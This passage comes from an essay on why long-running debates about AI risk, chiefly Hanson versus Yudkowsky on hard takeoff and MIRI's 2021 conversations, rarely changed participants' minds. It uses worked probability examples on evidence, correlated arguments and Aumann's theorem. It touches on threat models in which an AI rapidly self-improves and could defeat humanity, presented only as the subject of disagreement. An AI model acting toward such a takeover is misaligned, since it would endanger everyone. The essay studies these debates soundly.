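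His disagreements were narrower than the phrase "slow takeoff" might suggest. He thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but made assertions much stronger than his arguments supported. He also expected people to learn more from experiments and early failures than Yudkowsky did. He thought that by the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would already have killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. One reader said the list showed more agreement than they had expected. But most of that agreement had probably existed all along, so the list is weak evidence that either man had changed his mind.

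MIRI closed its series in early 2022 with a public discussion on LessWrong, which opened with Ngo's assessment of his own exchange. He didn't find Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he thought they couldn't support such a large conclusion. He expected further debate to stall on the same attitudes to abstraction, so he proposed trying to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to rederive its conclusions, which might reveal clearer cruxes.

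### Different cruxes

Part of the explanation may be that people won arguments that didn't matter to their opponents. In December 2008 Hanson was asking for evidence of many powerful architectural insights. But Yudkowsky's objection was that Hanson's analysis treated minds as "little black boxes" that nobody ever redesigned. Evidence about the number of insights wouldn't have changed his opinion of models that treat minds this way. The 2023 study found a similar mismatch between people who wanted to know about alignment and people who wanted to know about lethal technology.

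However, participants did sometimes find a shared question, and it didn't help much. Hanson and Yudkowsky both treated locality as a central issue in 2008, debated it again on stage in 2011, and kept their positions. Answering the most useful question in the 2023 study would have removed only about a twentieth of a typical pair's disagreement. Different cruxes explain why winning a point achieved so little, but not why people so rarely won one.

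### A past that fits both theories

Before the 2021 conversations, Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, about whether developers could turn nearly every alignment problem into an ordinary learning problem. Yudkowsky said he would be nervous about whether their difference was "testable before the mission-critical stage". If two theories predict the same events until the last one, no earlier event is a reason to switch from one theory to the other.

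Even evidence that favours one theory may not bring people's estimates closer together. Suppose Hanson gives Yudkowsky's theory a 1% chance of being right and Yudkowsky gives it 10%, and both see something that is twice as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. Hanson's odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%, and Yudkowsky's go from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to 16.

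Hanson would need evidence that favoured Yudkowsky's theory by 11 to 1, or about three and a half bits, to reach the 10% at which Yudkowsky started. The Olympiad result provided at most one bit.

This explanation is too favorable to the participants, because their theories didn't fit the past equally well. Hanson had doubted that simple general designs would achieve much, and Yudkowsky had expected a small team with modest hardware. Events surprised both of them, but each found a reason to think his main conclusion still held. Some of those reasons were good, but a theory will seem to fit whatever happened if its proponent can always revise it afterwards.

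### Several routes to one conclusion

On 9 December 2008 Yudkowsky compressed his case into three slogans. He first asked what happens to the steady doubling of computing power once computers do the research. Second, he argued that humans are so similar to chimpanzees in brain design, and so much more powerful, that the slope between them must be steep. Third, he noted that a human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and asked readers to imagine an AI suddenly acquiring a thousand times as much computing power. He said that, to some extent, any one of these factors could produce a hard takeoff by itself.

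If each of three routes has an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. An opponent who refuted one of them would lower the total only to 75%. Yudkowsky thought people underrate arguments of this kind. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that lawyers avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed for money, or for love, or for revenge, even though that claim is more probable than any one of the motives alone.

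The routes are much less independent than this calculation assumes. All three slogans depend on the assumption that more or better thinking quickly turns into more capability, without long waits for experiments or construction. None of them shows that a single project would keep its lead. Refuting a shared assumption would weaken all three at once, which is roughly what Hanson was trying to do when he argued about locality.

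Shah described the same mistake from the other direction in the MIRI discussion. Suppose someone thinks of ten ways to make AI safe that all rely on the same fact, which has a 10% chance of being true. The chance that at least one works is at most 10%, but treating them as independent would give about 65%. Shah denied reasoning this way, but the example shows how either camp could become too confident by counting the routes to the outcome it expects.

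### Few numbers

A lack of numbers made it hard to see where people differed. In 2008 Hanson supplied the figures for both sides. In the later MIRI discussion, the commenter Vaniver suggested why Yudkowsky so often said the future was hard to predict when others would have given a probability.

One way to forecast is to imagine a few futures in detail, perhaps two to five, and reweight them as news arrives. This gives firm answers about anything those futures specify and no answers about the rest. Another way is to estimate many features of the future separately. This gives a probability for almost any question, but the features may not fit together. Vaniver used both and suspected that Yudkowsky relied more on the first. Christiano compared his own thinking to drawing random samples and felt that it covered a much broader set of questions than Yudkowsky's did. He attributed most of the difference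 between them to how they communicated rather than how they thought.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on a bet because they forecast in such different ways. The lack of numbers mainly makes it hard to detect whether anyone changed their mind. It probably didn't prevent them from doing so, since the participants in the 2023 study made hundreds of numerical forecasts and hardly changed their estimates of the risk.

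### Discounting the other person's judgement

Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. It says that if two ideal reasoners start from the same beliefs, each knows the other's probability for an event, and both know that they know it, then the two probabilities must be equal. An ideal reasoner would treat a perfectly rational person's disagreement as evidence and take it fully into account. On 10 December 2008, in a post called "The Mechanics of Disagreement", Yudkowsky asked how two people who try to be rational can keep disagreeing.

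He used a coin toss as an example. The figures in his post contradict one another, but the idea works with slightly different ones. Suppose Ana and Ben are guessing how a fair coin landed. Ana has evidence that favours heads by 4 to 1, so she says 80%. Ben has evidence that favours tails by 6 to 1. If they trust each other completely, both multiply 4/1 by 1/6 and get odds of 4 to 6, which is a 40% chance of heads.

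Now suppose Ben thinks Ana overrates her evidence and counts it as only 2 to 1. That gives him odds of 2 to 6, so he says 25%. Ana can work out that if his odds are 1 to 3 and 2 to 1 of that came from her evidence, his own evidence must be 1 to 6. She combines this with her original 4 to 1 and stays at 40%.

| Who discounts | Ana's chance of heads | Ben's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
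| Ben counts Ana's evidence at half strength | 40% | 25% |
| Each counts the other's evidence at half strength | 57% | 25% |

In the last row they disagree about which side of the coin is more likely, although each knows what the other knows and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. They can't settle it by repeating their evidence, because they disagree about how much to trust the person presenting it. Yudkowsky wrote that an argument traced back to this level "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

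He listed three things a person might say to justify holding out: the other side's arguments are clearly flawed, the other side clearly hasn't taken my arguments into account, or the other side clearly trusts itself too much. He added that creationists say all three about scientists. Hanson pointed out that if Ana knew Ben would hold out only when she was clearly at fault in one of these ways, his holding out would itself show that she was at fault, and she should give way. So people can keep disagreeing only if there is some doubt about whether the other person disagrees only for good reasons.

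Hanson and Yudkowsky each thought the other misunderstood him. On 9 December Hanson contrasted his own "dry account" of impersonal competitive forces with what he took to be Yudkowsky's story, in which a few geniuses build a god. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't represent his views "even poorly". In 2012, more than four years after their debate began, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson treated the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy, and that he had never been able to persuade Hanson otherwise. Hanson said this wasn't a good description of his position, because he used those events only as a weak guide.

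The people in MIRI's conversations had more specific reasons for discounting one another's views. Yudkowsky told Shah in November 2021 that optimists describe future AI so abstractly that it can seem powerful when someone asks about power and safe when someone asks about safety. In the closing discussion, Soares illustrated the problem by noting that half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treats the two properties as independent will conclude that a quarter of numbers are both. He wanted optimists to describe at least one hopeful future in full, because a concrete example would expose any contradiction.

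Shah replied that the error can go either way. Half of whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by 4, so the same method gives an eighth as the share that are both. The true share is a quarter, because every multiple of 4 is even.

Vaniver then brought up plans for growing meat in tanks, which as he understood them needed the tanks to become both much bigger and much smaller. Shah responded with the example of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game *Dota 2*. People had listed the abilities it would need, including long-range planning, teamwork and an understanding of cause and effect, and had thought it highly improbable that one algorithm would have them all. A fairly standard learning method was enough. We can't settle whether the features of a safe AI are more like Shah's example or Vaniver's by arithmetic or by a general suspicion of optimists, because that is a question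 about AI.

Shah also objected to the suggestion that other researchers bring their ideas to Yudkowsky and wait for him to find the flaws. He said he tries to break his own proposals, doesn't agree with Yudkowsky's diagnoses, and usually doesn't ask because he doesn't expect the answer to be useful. Ngo argued more generally that other people seem to be missing something both when they know less than you do and when you are overconfident, so you can't tell from the impression which is true.

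The statistician Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, offers a different reason why the two men could disagree. He notes that Aumann's theorem assumes both people start from the same prior beliefs. He sees no compelling reason to call either person irrational for having a different prior as long as nobody can say which one is correct. If he is right, the two could trust each other's reasoning completely and still disagree.

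Discounting also can't fully explain the disagreement, because it depends on an earlier difference. If Ana and Ben had both started with evidence for heads, mistrust would have made them less confident without putting them on opposite sides.

### Loyalty and temperament

Each side in 2008 suspected that emotions were influencing the disagreement. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's picture of friendly AI as "total war" on everyone else was probably one emotional source of it. He admitted that others could suspect him of being emotionally unwilling to accept Hanson's future. Hanson thought people overrate dramatic stories, and in 2011 he compared the lone genius in a basement to a villain in a Bond film. Both men also had professional loyalties. Yudkowsky had founded an institute to work on the danger, while Hanson's case gave the leading role to his own field, economics.

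Social pressure may also affect which disagreements people voice. After Christiano published his 2022 list, one researcher said they had privately written a similar one. Yudkowsky asked why they had kept it private, and whether people were afraid to disagree with him openly until Christiano did.

These motives are plausible, but one can tell an equally good story about every participant, so they don't show who is right. In the MIRI discussion, a commenter called Raemon recalled someone repeatedly telling him that his arguments were rationalisations for a particular bias. He examined his reasons, found them good, and dismissed the criticism. He eventually concluded that they had both been correct, because he had both the bias and good reasons.

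Loyalty doesn't explain the pattern of disagreement very well either. Most of the superforecasters in the 2023 study had no career in AI to protect, and they moved as little as the specialists. Hanson and Yudkowsky could also agree on an unpopular idea, one that most people would find at least as strange as a foom. On 12 December 2008, as their debate was ending, Hanson announced that they both favoured cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that future technology can revive them.

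### Whether they should have moved more

Perhaps the participants moved about as much as they should have. Hanson and Yudkowsky had shared a blog and already knew many of each other's arguments. Two people debating the same facts learn little from each other, apart from the occasional argument that one of them hadn't considered. People often did change their views when new facts emerged. Christiano became more inclined to believe in fast progress in AI mathematics, and three *AI 2027* authors moved their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years within months of publishing it.

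People can be right to change their estimates only slightly after a debate, even if those estimates are wrong. In 2023, the concerned group's final median estimate of the risk was more than 150 times the sceptics'. If both groups were right to keep their estimates after eight weeks of argument, at least one had started far from the best estimate.

The debates may also have been more useful to people who weren't taking part. Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing than Hanson through most of the book and still said he didn't know who was right, but he did change his mind about individual arguments. He had often introduced newcomers to the subject with the version Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager of the argument about researchers who run on their own chips. He came to think this was a mistake, because an intelligent newcomer can easily find objections to that version and will then wrongly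 dismiss the whole idea.

Häggström also thought Yudkowsky might not have fully answered a question raised by Hanson's example of Engelbart. Word processors help people do research, including research on better word processors, yet they didn't set off an intelligence explosion. The obvious reply is that writing is a small part of research, perhaps 2%, while the thinking inside an AI might be 90%. But improvements to the 90% could also yield less and less once the remaining work became the bottleneck. Yudkowsky might answer that a smarter AI would find ways to speed up the remaining work too, but Häggström wondered why people with better word processors couldn't do the same.

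Researchers later returned to the question with better tools, first in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper and then in the 2026 estimate by Cunningham and his co-authors. Economists might well have made that estimate even if the debates had never happened, because AI companies had made the question urgent by then.
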